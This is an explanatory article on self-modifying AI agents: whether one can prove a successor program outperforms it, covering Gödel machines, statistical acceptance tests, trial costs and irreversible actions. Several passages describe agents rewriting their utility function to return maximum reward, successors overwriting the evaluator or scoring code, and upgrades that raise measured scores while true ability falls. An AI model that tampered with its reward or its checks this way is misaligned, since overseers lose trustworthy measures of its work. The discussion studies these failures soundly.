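# Whether an AI agent can prove that a successor program will outperform it before running it

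## The choice between keeping a program and replacing it

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that acts in some environment and can overwrite its own code. When it finds another program that might do its work better, it can keep its current code or replace itself with the new program. The choice resembles an ordinary software upgrade, except that there may be no engineer to compare the versions or restore the old one. Computer scientists and logicians have argued since at least 2003 about what the agent should require before it switches. One demanding answer is that it should have a mathematical proof that the new program will do better before running it at all.

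The incumbent is the program the agent is running now, and the successor is the program that may replace it. A self-rewrite replaces some or all of the incumbent's code with the successor's. A trial means running the successor and measuring its results before deciding whether to adopt it.

### An agent with one life

In *Gödel Machines*, a technical report from the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, Schmidhuber (2003) models the agent as a computer with a single life of time steps numbered 1 to T, where the agent may or may not know T in advance. At each step the hardware performs one elementary operation, which changes the computer's memory and sometimes the outside world. The computer receives inputs from the world, some of which count as reward or punishment. The program is stored in memory that it can write to, so it can rewrite itself without special machinery.

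A robot may have this ability even if nobody designed it in. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) points out that a physical agent with versatile actuators can usually find some way to damage its own internals or reprogram its source code. The paper treats the self-rewrite as one more action: whatever the agent does at a given step affects the world and also selects the policy, the rule for choosing actions, that will be in charge at the next step. (The paper admits that this overstates the ability, since it lets the agent make any change at any time.)

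Utility is the number the agent tries to maximise. In Schmidhuber's typical case it is the expected total reward from the present step t to the end of the agent's life:

u(t) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Here r(k) is the reward at step k, and E is the probability-weighted average over the ways the world might respond. A delivery robot that earns one point per parcel and is expected to deliver 10,000 more parcels before it wears out has a utility of 10,000. Utility can also be defined in other ways, such as reward in the worst case or reward per unit of time, as long as the definition can be written formally.

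Suppose the robot has 1,000 hours left and delivers 10 parcels an hour. A successor would deliver 12 an hour, but the self-rewrite takes 50 hours. Keeping the current program yields 10,000 parcels, while switching at once yields 950 × 12 = 11,400. If the robot first stops work for 200 hours to decide, switching yields only 750 × 12 = 9,000, fewer than if it had never considered switching. The agent therefore has to count the time it spends deciding, and Schmidhuber's utility function does account for the time spent on all its computation, including the search for proofs.

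An agent might also rewrite its utility function, which makes "better" ambiguous. Under Schmidhuber's rule, the agent evaluates the change using its present utility function. Enormous rewards that a successor's new utility function would assign for nothing therefore don't count in the successor's favor.

### Why the incumbent is badly placed to judge

In the robot example, the figure of 12 parcels an hour was given. A real incumbent would have to calculate it, and the figure depends on everything the successor will do for the rest of the agent's life, including how it acts in situations that have not yet arisen and how it rewrites itself.

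The forum post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* isolates this last difficulty in a game. A player starts with a score of one. In each round an opponent presents a program, and the player can take the winnings and stop, double the score, or self-destruct and lose everything. A player who doubles hands the next move to the program just presented, which then faces the same options with a new program. The opponent will bring about self-destruction if it can. The player must therefore accept only a program that will not self-destruct and that will itself accept only programs meeting this same condition, for as long as the game lasts. The game deliberately leaves out another part of the real problem, the comparison of expected utility before and after the switch.

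The agent deciding whether to switch to a successor may be less capable than that successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, classifies this problem as one of "robust delegation". The agent has more power before the switch because it chooses the successor, but the successor has more power afterwards because it is much more intelligent.

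An incumbent program cannot work out in advance every move of the successors most worth having. A comment under the post about the game points out that if a parent program can precompute its child's exact actions, the child cannot be smarter than the parent, whereas the interesting case is a child with more memory and faster processors. A reply in the same thread objects that the parent does not need to predict those actions. In the version of the game it describes, a program lacks the time to compute what nearly all of its descendants will do, but can still safely accept any successor that it can prove equivalent to itself. This is correct, but equivalence covers the same program made faster or smaller, not one that makes better choices. To accept a program that makes better choices, the incumbent needs general knowledge, like that of a programmer who knows that a sorting routine will return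 its list in order without knowing what the list will contain.

Any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed successor is a gate. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a gate is hard to build because it has to stop and give a verdict, while whether the successor is really better can depend on behaviour that goes on without limit. They call a gate sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts every real improvement. A gate that rejects every successor is sound but useless, because it also rejects every improvement.

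### Proofs and their limits

A proof can supply general knowledge about a program. Proofs are written in a formal system, a fixed set of axioms (statements used as starting points) and inference rules (which produce new statements from old ones) that lets a machine check each step. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, for instance, the total reward goes up by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input is "11".

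A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. For example, the rule of modus ponens lets us derive "the robot stops" from "if the battery is flat, the robot stops" and "the battery is flat". A machine can check a proof by confirming each line in turn, which takes no insight and usually little time. The agent's target theorem is that switching now yields more utility than not switching. The part of the agent that looks for a proof of this theorem is called the proof searcher.

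A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In standard logic, a system that proves both "the robot stops" and "the robot does not stop" can prove any statement, including that any given successor will outperform the current program. A system is sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. For example, a system whose axioms include a battery life of ten hours, when the battery really lasts six, is unsound but may still be consistent.

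Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes ordinary arithmetic and a machine can list its axioms. For example, Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove the statement "Peano arithmetic never proves that 0 = 1", assuming that the statement is true. A stronger system can prove it, but the theorem also applies to that system. This matters for self-rewrites because an incumbent that relies on its successor's proofs needs some reason to think that those proofs lead to truths. If both programs use the same formal system, the incumbent has to justify trusting the system it already uses.

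Another limit is the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will eventually stop on any given input. No program can do this correctly in every case. If a perfect predictor existed, one could write a program that consults the predictor about itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Even a single case can be hard. For example, suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Determining whether it ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, an old problem in number theory.

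Successors can have the same problem, since an agent in the model of Moser and colleagues may run arbitrary code and never return an answer. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. People can still work out whether a particular program will finish, such as a loop that counts down from ten. They can also find out whether any program answers within 1,000 steps by running it for that many steps, if they have the computing time.

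An agent that is to prove things about its own future also needs a description of its own program. The program can't contain a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another, and so on without end, but it can contain instructions for producing one. Here is an example in English: print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction. Programmers can do the same in code, and Schmidhuber relies on this when he writes that an agent's initial program can hold a complete description of the hardware and of itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, which Moser and colleagues use, shows more generally that programs can be written to depend on their own description in any computable way.

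### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Saying that an agent can prove its successor is better may mean that a proof exists, that the agent can find it in time, or that the proof's conclusion is true of the world. An agent can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Whether a proof of the target theorem exists depends on the axioms and rules, not on the speed of the computer. Schmidhuber accepts that even a machine with unlimited resources must pass over improvements that its axioms are too weak to prove, and that one can construct environments and utility functions in which it never proves a target theorem at all. This does not trouble him, because he thinks humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. That seems too quick, since people often adopt improvements without proof after trying them.

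Finding a proof takes time and memory. A brute-force search tries all possible proofs in order of size, so the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Even with two ways to continue at each line, a proof of 100 lines is one of 2^100 candidates, or about 10^30. Checking the right candidate is quick, but the agent has to find it first. Some useful proofs may still be short. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The agent has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but Schmidhuber expects that it could easily prove that leaving now is better than staying in.

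Any proof about future reward rests on axioms about how the world responds to the agent, and logic alone cannot establish that those axioms are true. Schmidhuber allows axioms as loose as "the world follows some computable probability distribution" or as tight as a complete description of a fully predictable environment. Tighter axioms let the agent prove more but are more likely to be false. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post announcing a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, notes that proofs are only as strong as their axioms. The post sees the best prospects for proof in changes inside a computer chip, where events are highly deterministic. Even there the premises are idealised. Schmidhuber notes that all physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic agent would have to work with statements that hold only with some probability.

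Many quick objections confuse whether a proof exists, whether the agent can find it, and whether the agent's axioms describe the world accurately. Gödel's theorems concern the existence of proofs, and they rule out only some. The objection that theorem proving is too hard for machines concerns the search for a proof, and it weakens as automatic provers improve. But a faster prover does not correct inaccurate axioms, such as a delivery robot's outdated description of the streets.

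### Three positions

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a self-modifying agent, rewrites its code only after its proof searcher has proved a target theorem, which states that making the change is better than continuing with the current code. A literature on self-reference holds that an agent that insists on proof cannot in general certify a successor that reasons as it does, because of a result in logic known as Löb's theorem. This literature goes back to a 2011 argument by Yudkowsky, reported in *so you want to save the world*, and continues in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). The builders of the self-improving coding agents of 2025 and 2026, several of which appear in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rely on testing instead of proof. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), for example, drops the demand for proof as impractical and asks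 for experimental evidence that the new version performs better.

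## What it costs to try the successor out

An engineer can test whether a program factors large numbers correctly by running it and multiplying the factors it returns. The check takes a moment, and if the program fails, the engineer can try another. Levin's universal search, an older method that Schmidhuber compares with his own, works best on problems like this, where a machine can verify an answer quickly.

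Schmidhuber argues that an agent seeking reward cannot test a successor in the same way. Its utility counts reward to the end of its life, so measuring the utility of a single program would in principle take that whole life and leave no time to use the result. The agent would also need a second life to run the incumbent for comparison.

The argument is right about exact measurement, but it does not rule out estimating a lifelong value from a sample, as people do when they test-drive a car for twenty minutes. Schmidhuber's own design allows this. He writes that conducting an experiment can have higher expected utility than going without it, even if the agent learns only that it should carry on as before. He also concedes that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to determine its output. A trial is therefore another action that uses resources, and how much it uses depends largely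 on how small a difference the agent needs to detect.

### How long a trial has to be

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the proof with a statistical certificate, which is test evidence that limits the probability of error. In each paired comparison of its basic test, the incumbent and the successor attempt the same randomly drawn task, and the agent records the difference between their scores, which range from 0 to 1. Let μ be the successor's true average advantage, α the risk of accepting a successor that is no better, and β the risk of missing a real improvement.

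The agent fixes the number of comparisons, n, in advance. It adopts the successor only if the average difference is larger than a safety margin of √(2 ln(1/α)/n), which keeps the risk of a false acceptance at or below α. A real improvement may still have an unlucky run. But with probability at least 1 − β, its average will fall short of μ by no more than √(2 ln(1/β)/n). The successor therefore passes with at least that probability if μ is larger than the two quantities added together. Solving for n gives:

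n > (2/μ²) (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the formula gives these figures for an agent with 100,000 steps left to live:

| True advantage per step (μ) | Sufficient comparisons | Gain from switching at once, over 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | about 530 | 20,000 |
| 0.05 | about 8,440 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | about 211,000 | 1,000 |

Halving the successor's advantage quadruples the length of the trial needed to confirm it. An advantage of 0.01 is still worth 1,000 points to this agent, but confirming it by this method would take more than twice the agent's lifetime.

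These numbers are sufficient for one particular test, but a better test can need far fewer comparisons. Wu and colleagues calculate how well the best possible test would perform if each comparison is a win or a loss and the true advantage is 0.10. With 512 comparisons and α = 0.05, it would detect the improvement about 73% of the time. The formula gives about 1,660 comparisons for the same reliability, roughly three times as many.

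Trying several successors makes each trial longer. If an agent tests twenty useless successors at α = 0.05, it can expect to accept about one of them by chance. Dividing α by twenty guards against this, but raises the number of comparisons needed to detect an advantage of 0.05 from 8,440 to about 12,600. Twenty trials of that length would take 252,000 steps. An agent with 100,000 steps could finish only seven and would have few steps left in which to benefit from a better successor. It could therefore try more programs than Schmidhuber's limit of one, but the number would still be limited.

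### A trial in the middle of a life

Suppose 100,000 steps remain and the incumbent earns 0.60 points a step. The agent gives the successor control for 8,440 steps and calculates after each one what the incumbent would have earned. If the successor earns 0.40 a step, the agent loses 8,440 × 0.20, or about 1,690 points, during the trial. If it earns 0.65, the agent gains about 420 points during the trial and about 4,580 more by adopting the successor for the remaining 91,560 steps.

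Whether to run the trial depends on how likely the agent thinks the better outcome is. If 0.40 and 0.65 are the only possibilities, switching at once either gains 5,000 points or loses 20,000, so it is worthwhile only when the better outcome has a probability above 80%. The trial is worthwhile from about 27%, even allowing for a 10% chance that it misses the improvement. It remains the best choice until the agent is about 98% sure, when the agent may as well switch immediately.

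The example makes trials look easier than they often are, because it assumes the agent can tell what the incumbent would have earned. An agent in the world often can't, since each action changes the situation that follows. It could alternate between the two programs, but this doubles the trial to 16,880 steps and cuts the later gain to about 4,160. Each program would also start from the situation the other left. If the successor runs down a delivery robot's battery and the incumbent has to recharge it, the successor's actions lower the incumbent's score. The formula assumes independent draws, but consecutive steps taken by a single agent are seldom independent.

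### Rare disasters

An average score is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose the successor has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step of an accident that destroys the robot. A trial of 8,440 steps has about a 43% chance of ending without such an accident, and the robot's average score may then look excellent.

To show with 95% confidence that the successor's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the agent needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of n clean runs would be (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 29,956. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, their gate made no false acceptances in 2,000 runs on one set of tasks, but they note that the true rate could still be about 0.19%. They also say that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses.

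Even an accident rate of 1 in 10,000 steps is far too high for an agent with 100,000 steps ahead of it, because it would have ten accidents on average. For a 95% chance of getting through those steps unharmed, the rate must be about 1 in 2 million. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 5.8 million steps without an accident, or 58 times the agent's remaining life. This ratio is the same however long the remaining life is. Schmidhuber's argument therefore applies fully to fatal accidents, since no agent can run enough trials in its lifetime to show that a successor will probably survive the rest of that lifetime. If the successor is in fact dangerous, the trial itself is likely to cause a fatal accident.

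### Effects outside the trial

More comparisons do not help if the successor's faults appear only after the trial has ended. A robot that skips its maintenance may deliver more parcels every day for a month and then break down. Moser and colleagues show that such losses can build up over a series of upgrades, each of which passes its test. In a small version of their construction, the first program solves all ten benchmark tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0. The next program solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one not at all, which raises the measured score to 1 but lowers the true score from 10 to 9. After five upgrades, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five. Its measured score has risen with every upgrade, reaching 5, while its true score has fallen to 5.

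The test misses the lost abilities because they need more time than it allows, not because any program in this series is trying to cheat. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss here. But this only works if the tester can run the test for longer than the delay, and an agent with one life cannot wait to see effects that arrive near the end of that life.

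Conditions may also change after the trial. A robot that performed well over a dry summer may slide off the road in January, and testing it on 8,440 more summer deliveries would not have revealed this. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only for the conditions from which they drew the test tasks, and that different conditions would require a new argument.

Some actions cannot be undone, so even one step of a trial may do permanent harm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. An agent without prior knowledge can find out which is which only by choosing, and then it is too late to switch. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a similar pair of environments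 to show that no agent can learn to do well in every possible world, because any agent's losses will grow in proportion to time in one of the two.

According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), most learning methods with proven performance either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training. Methods that guarantee good results across sufficiently general environments keep exploring, so they fall into every trap they encounter. Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor shrinks to zero, and the agent asks for help less and less often. An incumbent could mentor its successor, but the theorem guarantees only that the successor would do nearly as well as the incumbent, not that it would outperform it, which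 is the purpose of a self-rewrite.

Running a successor can be irreversible, since a program in control of the machine may overwrite the incumbent or the scoring code. Wu and colleagues therefore require a protected layer, containing the evaluator and the test data, that no candidate can modify. This is sensible engineering, but it gives up part of the original ambition, because Schmidhuber's agent may rewrite all of its software, including the part that judges rewrites.

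A successor that scores well may also have worse descendants than one with a modest score. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, studied coding agents that edit their own code. They compared the score used to choose each agent as a parent with how well its descendants eventually performed. For two earlier methods that choose parents by benchmark results, the correlation (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation) was between 0.27 and 0.44 on two sets of programming tasks. Wang and colleagues instead pool the test results of an agent's descendants. This raised the correlation to 0.63 and 0.78, but it requires creating and testing those descendants first.

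Coding is probably a favourable case, since an agent that writes better code has at least some of the skill it needs to rewrite itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) observes that the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on this link. A parcel robot's work has no such link to self-modification, so we can't tell from a month of flawless deliveries how well it will edit its own program.

### Copies, simulators and early stopping

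Many of these drawbacks arise because the agent experiments on itself. A software developer can run a copy of the successor on a separate machine while the incumbent keeps working, reset the machine after every test, and delete the copy if it fails. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume a setting of this kind instead of Schmidhuber's single life. In their setting, earlier tests do not influence later ones and only the agent chosen at the end counts, so a bad successor wastes some computing time but does no other harm.

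Trying out a successor can take very little time and computing. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier, produced a modified version, and compared the two on 25,000 randomly drawn images, which took about 31 seconds on one graphics card. Training the modified version and two alternatives had taken about 70 minutes. The test accepted the modification, whose accuracy was 11.9 percentage points higher, and later rejected a second modification that showed no gain. Demanding a proof before such a comparison would waste effort. But classifying an image does not alter the next image, and the developers could draw on the same collection as often as they liked.

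Stopping a trial early saves more. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier systems kept testing an agent even after it had failed nine tasks in a row, whereas theirs chooses which agent to test next after every test. In the worked case above, the agent could check after 530 steps whether the successor was clearly worse. If the successor earned 0.40, the agent would have at least a 90% chance of noticing, which would cut its loss from 1,690 points to about 106. Rejecting a successor early never raises the risk of a false acceptance, but accepting one early does if the agent keeps checking an ordinary statistical test until it passes. Wu and colleagues therefore use a test that stays valid whenever the agent checks it.

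Tests that take little compute still add up when most candidates are useless. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) searched for better versions of a coding agent, using 8,496 evaluations per run on one benchmark and 9,280 on another. They also tried to predict how well an edit would do before running it, based on its text and the parent version's score. The predictions ranked edits only slightly better than chance, with a correlation of 0.18 to 0.34, and fitting them took 6,144 of the evaluations. Still, in one setting, a search using them reached 87.0% on unseen problems, against 84.2% for a search guided by the parent's score alone. A weak prediction can evidently help choose which trials to run, but the trials are still necessary.

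Simulators extend the method to robots and other agents whose mistakes would do more than waste computing time. A simulated robot can crash 10,000 times without damaging anything, which makes the 30,000 clean runs practical. But the results are only as good as the simulator. If it leaves out ice, the successor will pass without being tested on ice, just as a proof can go through because its axioms leave out ice.

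Preparation of this kind can also fail when the real task differs from the practice. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Live Once*, consider a robot that must retrieve an object from a building after a disaster. The robot may have experience of the building from before, but it has only one attempt and faces unknown obstacles. They found that learning methods designed for repeated attempts often had trouble recovering from unfamiliar situations.

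Copies in the real world have a different limitation, because running them in parallel adds more short trials without making any trial longer. A company with a hundred delivery robots could install the successor on all of them and record 8,440 deliveries in a working day, though it would be safer to begin with one robot in case of accidents. Even after a day with all hundred, the company would have no record of how the successor performs on its hundredth day, when the batteries have aged and the successor may have begun to rewrite itself.

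## What a proof would have to establish

A proof would let the incumbent compare two possible futures without living through either. Schmidhuber writes the target theorem as an inequality:

u[s(t1) ⊕ (switchbit(t1) = 1), Env(t1)] > u[s(t1) ⊕ (switchbit(t1) = 0), Env(t1)]

Here s(t1) is the machine's entire memory at time step t1, written as one string of bits. It includes the incumbent's code, its stored data, the clock and the latest input. Env(t1) is the state of the outside world at the same step. The switchbit is a bit of memory that starts at 0, and the machine sets it to 1 to begin a self-rewrite. The symbol ⊕ here means "with this change made", so s(t1) ⊕ (switchbit(t1) = 1) is the memory as it will be at t1, but with the switchbit set to 1. The utility the agent can expect from t1 onwards, given that memory and that world, is u.

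The successor enters the formula only through s(t1), which includes a program in memory called switchprog that carries out the rewrite. Switchprog may change one subroutine or replace all the software, but it cannot change the few parts that the hardware reserves for itself, such as the clock. The two sides of the inequality therefore describe the same machine and world at the same moment and differ in only one bit.

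Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that the theorem compares two lifelong paths rather than two programs. One path starts with the switch, and the other continues from the current program. The second path includes the possibility that the current program may decline a rewrite now but make a different one later.

### Why the theorem names a time

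The machine's state keeps changing while the proof searcher works. A proof that the agent should switch at step 5,000 is useless if the searcher finishes it at step 5,200. The theorem therefore has to be about a moment in the near future.

Suppose the searcher finishes a proof for t1 = 10,000 at step 9,200. The instruction check() confirms that the last line of the proof has the form of a target theorem, then calculates whether enough time remains to set the switchbit before step 10,000. If so, it sets the bit, waits until t1 has passed, and hands control to switchprog. If the searcher had finished at step 9,999, check() would probably have left the bit at 0, and the agent would have needed a proof for a later t1. Only check() can set the switchbit or start switchprog.

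### Settling for "at least as high"

Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. The agent may then rewrite itself once it has proved that the change will not make things worse.

The proof can be much easier if it only has to show that the successor is no worse than the incumbent. For example, a successor to a delivery robot's program might behave exactly like the incumbent but skip a calculation when two parcels in a row have the same address. The agent may easily prove that the successor is never slower. To prove that the successor is better, it would also have to show that such parcels have some chance of arriving and that the time saved would lead to more reward.

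The strict version can also block a useful rewrite when a delay would do no harm. Suppose the robot receives a single payment on Friday and needs a new route planner by Thursday night. On Monday, switching immediately and switching on Tuesday lead to the same payment. If the incumbent would switch in time anyway, the strict theorem is false on Monday, and the agent has to wait until further delay would lower its payoff. The relaxed version lets it switch on Monday. It also lets the agent make pointless changes, such as renaming its variables, if it can prove that they don't lower its payoff. Schmidhuber uses the relaxed version in his example of the empty fridge.

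### The premises

The agent cannot derive either version from logic alone. Schmidhuber's design supplies axioms of six kinds.

Hardware axioms describe how the memory changes from one step to the next. In one example, a 64-bit machine stores the address of the current instruction as a number, which goes up by one at each step unless another bit signals a jump. The searcher can work out what programs will do, including its own code, by chaining many such statements together.

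Reward axioms specify which inputs count as reward or punishment, such as the signal a robot receives when it bumps into an obstacle. They also assign a penalty to each instruction and physical action, and define how rewards and penalties add up over the agent's life. Without these penalties, a slow program that gives perfect answers would score as well as a fast one.

Environment axioms restrict how the world may respond to the agent's outputs, and they are the premises most likely to be wrong. Schmidhuber allows assumptions from very loose to very tight, and there are useful ones in between. For instance, the designer might assume that the current input always reveals the complete state of the world, as the board does in noughts and crosses.

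The agent also needs ordinary arithmetic, calculus and probability theory, plus rules for handling strings of bits, so that it can derive predictions from the other axioms. In Schmidhuber's example, if certain bits have certain values now, there is a more than 99.8% probability that a particular input will arrive within the next 15,597 steps.

Initial state axioms record what the memory contained at step 1, including the program itself. The agent needs these to predict its own behaviour if it does not switch. Finally, utility axioms define u, the quantity the searcher compares.

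The list of axioms can change. Schmidhuber suggests that the agent might add theorems it has already derived to the list, which would save it from deriving them again.

### A successor with a shorter cycle

Consider an incumbent that reads a request, works out an answer and sends it in a cycle of 4 steps, earning 1 reward per cycle. A proposed successor sends the same answers in a cycle of 3 steps. The self-rewrite takes 50 steps, and 100,000 steps remain. Rounded down to whole rewards, the totals are:

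- Never switching: 100,000 / 4 = 25,000
- Switching now: (100,000 − 50) / 3 = 33,316
- Making the same switch 1,000 steps later: 1,000 / 4 + (100,000 − 1,000 − 50) / 3 = 33,233

To establish the figure of 33,316, the agent must prove that:

- the successor gives the same answer as the incumbent to every request it could receive
- the successor never takes more than 3 steps to complete a cycle
- the self-rewrite takes no more than 50 steps and leaves the successor's code and data intact.

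The agent can prove the step counts from the hardware axioms by adding up instructions, if the code has no loops of unpredictable length. Proving that both programs give the same answers may be harder, especially if the successor uses a different method.

The agent also has to prove something about the world, namely that faster answers will bring in more reward. If requests arrive only once every 4 steps, the successor will spend one step in each cycle waiting. It will earn 24,987, slightly less than the incumbent would have, because the agent spent 50 steps on the rewrite.

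Schmidhuber notes that the agent only has to prove which choice has the higher utility, which it can do without calculating exact totals. His example is doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines, which may clearly be worth the small amount of time it takes, whatever the exact utility. In the cycle example, switching beats never switching as long as the rewrite takes fewer than 25,000 steps. An agent that can't prove that the rewrite takes at most 50 steps could prove a limit of 1,000 and still reach the same conclusion.

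The agent loses 1/12 of a reward for each step of delay, the difference between earning 1/3 and 1/4 per step, so it has a reason not to set t1 too far ahead. Allowing 1,000 steps to check the proof would mean losing about 83 rewards, but if the margin is too small, t1 could pass before the agent can use the proof.

### Using observations in the proof

Schmidhuber's machine can add a line to a proof by reading its own memory, as well as by using axioms and inference rules. An instruction called state2theorem turns the contents of a stretch of memory into a theorem about what it contained at a particular time. In his example, the machine calls the instruction at step 7,770,000 and obtains the theorem that bits 6 to 9 contained "1001" at step 7,775,555. The theorem refers to a time 5,555 steps after the call because reading the memory takes time.

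Running a program can supply part of a proof about it, because the machine does not have to derive from its initial state a fact that the computation has already shown to be true. Suppose the requests in the cycle example are 8 bits long and neither program remembers anything between cycles. There are then only 256 possible requests, and the agent can run both programs on all of them in 256 × 7 = 1,792 steps, plus the time to record the answers. The hardware axioms imply that the same code with the same input always gives the same answer, so the agent can combine them with these observations to prove that the two programs agree on every request.

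If the agent stops work for those 1,792 steps, it gives up about 600 of the roughly 8,300 rewards it stands to gain. That is worthwhile, but only possible because there are few cases. Requests of 64 bits would give about 18 billion billion cases, so the agent would have to reason about the code instead of checking each case.

Some parts of memory are hard to observe. The address of the current instruction, for example, changes many times while the machine reads it. Schmidhuber's instruction first checks whether the requested bits will stay the same while they are read, and adds no theorem if they might change.

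A more serious danger is that observations of the outside world can contradict the axioms. For example, an environment axiom might guarantee that a door is always open, and the robot's sensor might then report that it is closed. If the other axioms treat the sensor as infallible, the formal system contains a contradiction, and the searcher can prove any target theorem. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid this problem. An axiom that gives the door a 99% chance of being open is consistent with a report that it is closed.

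### What the incumbent might still find

So far, the example has compared switching with never switching and with making the same switch later. But if the switchbit stays at 0, the incumbent's proof searcher keeps running and may find a better rewrite. The right-hand side of the target theorem includes every rewrite the incumbent would go on to make. *The New AI*, another of Schmidhuber's papers, treats a rewrite as the best available because, provably, no alternative that further searching could find is "worth waiting for". This is the basis of his claim that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal.

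Suppose that another 1,000 steps of searching would produce a program with a 2-step cycle. An agent that waits for it would earn 1,000 / 4 + 98,950 / 2 = 49,725 rewards. If the 3-step successor has no proof searcher, an agent that switches to it now can't switch again and will earn only 33,316. The target theorem is then false, even though the successor works a third faster than the incumbent.

Even a small chance of finding a better program can justify waiting. Suppose the search will produce the 2-step program only if a certain input arrives during the next 1,000 steps, and that otherwise the agent will adopt the 3-step program when those steps end. Waiting is then the better choice if the input has more than about a 0.5% chance of arriving, because the agent risks 83 rewards for a chance to gain more than 16,000.

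If the search does not depend on new inputs, its outcome is already fixed, but the agent may have no quick way to learn it. Running the search for 1,000 steps takes 1,000 steps, which is the delay the agent was trying to avoid. The agent needs a proof because it cannot rely on a guess that the search is unlikely to find something better. In Schmidhuber's basic design, the expectation in the utility function covers uncertainty about how the world will respond, not uncertainty about the result of a fixed computation.

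The agent could try to prove a limit on how well any program it finds later can perform. Suppose the hardware needs at least one step to read a request, one to work out the answer and one to send it. Then no program can complete a cycle in fewer than 3 steps, so a delay can only reduce the total. This argument covers every program the search might find, so the agent doesn't have to examine any of them.

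Such a limit must also rule out ways of earning more without shortening the cycle. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a life of 100 years that proves it should spend 10 of them building faster hardware. His utility function also allows for actions that extend the machine's life. An agent with options like these can't derive a limit from its present hardware alone. A limit is easiest to prove when the best behaviour is obvious, as in a world where the agent gets the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. Schmidhuber accepts that in such a world the agent may delete its proof searcher.

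Without a limit on speed, the agent would need a limit on what the search will find in the time available. A 2-step program would be worth waiting for if the search found it within about the next 66,600 steps. The agent would therefore have to prove that its own searcher would find no such program during the first two-thirds of its remaining lifetime.

A successor that keeps the proof searcher avoids most of this difficulty, because the agent can adopt the 3-step program now and the 2-step program when the search finds it. The table is based on the assumption that the search runs at the same speed in both programs but stops during a rewrite.

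| What the agent does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Never switches | 25,000 |
| Switches now to a 3-step program without a searcher | 33,316 |
| Waits 1,000 steps, then switches to a 2-step program | 49,725 |
| Switches now to a 3-step program with a searcher, then to the 2-step program after 1,000 more steps | 49,783 |

Switching now is better by 58 rewards. The agent does not need to know what the later program will be, because it would find the same program either way. But the first rewrite delays the second by 50 steps. At the 2-step program's speed, the agent loses 25 rewards in that time, which the 3-step program takes 300 steps to make up. If the better program were due in fewer than 300 steps, the agent would do better to wait for it. The agent must still prove that this won't happen, which is a much smaller task than predicting the next 66,600 steps. It might do so by reading in its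 own code that the searcher is about to spend 300 steps clearing its memory.

Keeping the searcher also complicates the left-hand side of the inequality, because the successor may rewrite itself. Schmidhuber (2009) argues in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* that these later rewrites would not be destructive, because the agent makes the first rewrite only if it has proved that doing so is useful for all the later ones that follow from it. In the cycle example, the agent can rely on both programs containing the same searcher. If the successor's searcher used different methods, the agent would have to prove something about the rewrites that the new searcher would accept.

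### Better by whose standard

Both sides of the target theorem use the same function u, the agent's utility function before the switch. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by Tom Everitt and three colleagues, shows why this matters by comparing three ways an agent might judge its future.

A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. For example, such an agent might play chess through a text interface and receive a reward for winning. If a bug in the interface let it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score of 1, it would do so, because every future would then get that score. It would then have no reason to win at chess.

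An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, even after it rewrites itself. It sees no difference between a harmless rewrite and a disastrous one, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it accounts for the new policy being in control. It would leave the chess command alone because it can foresee that its future self would stop trying to win.

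The target theorem requires the realistic kind of judgement, in which the agent uses its present utility function to evaluate what the new code would do. The hardware axioms let the agent work out that behaviour. The agent can still change its utility function if the new one would lead to better results as measured by the present one. For instance, a robot that values only delivering parcels might deliver more of them if it also valued keeping its battery charged.

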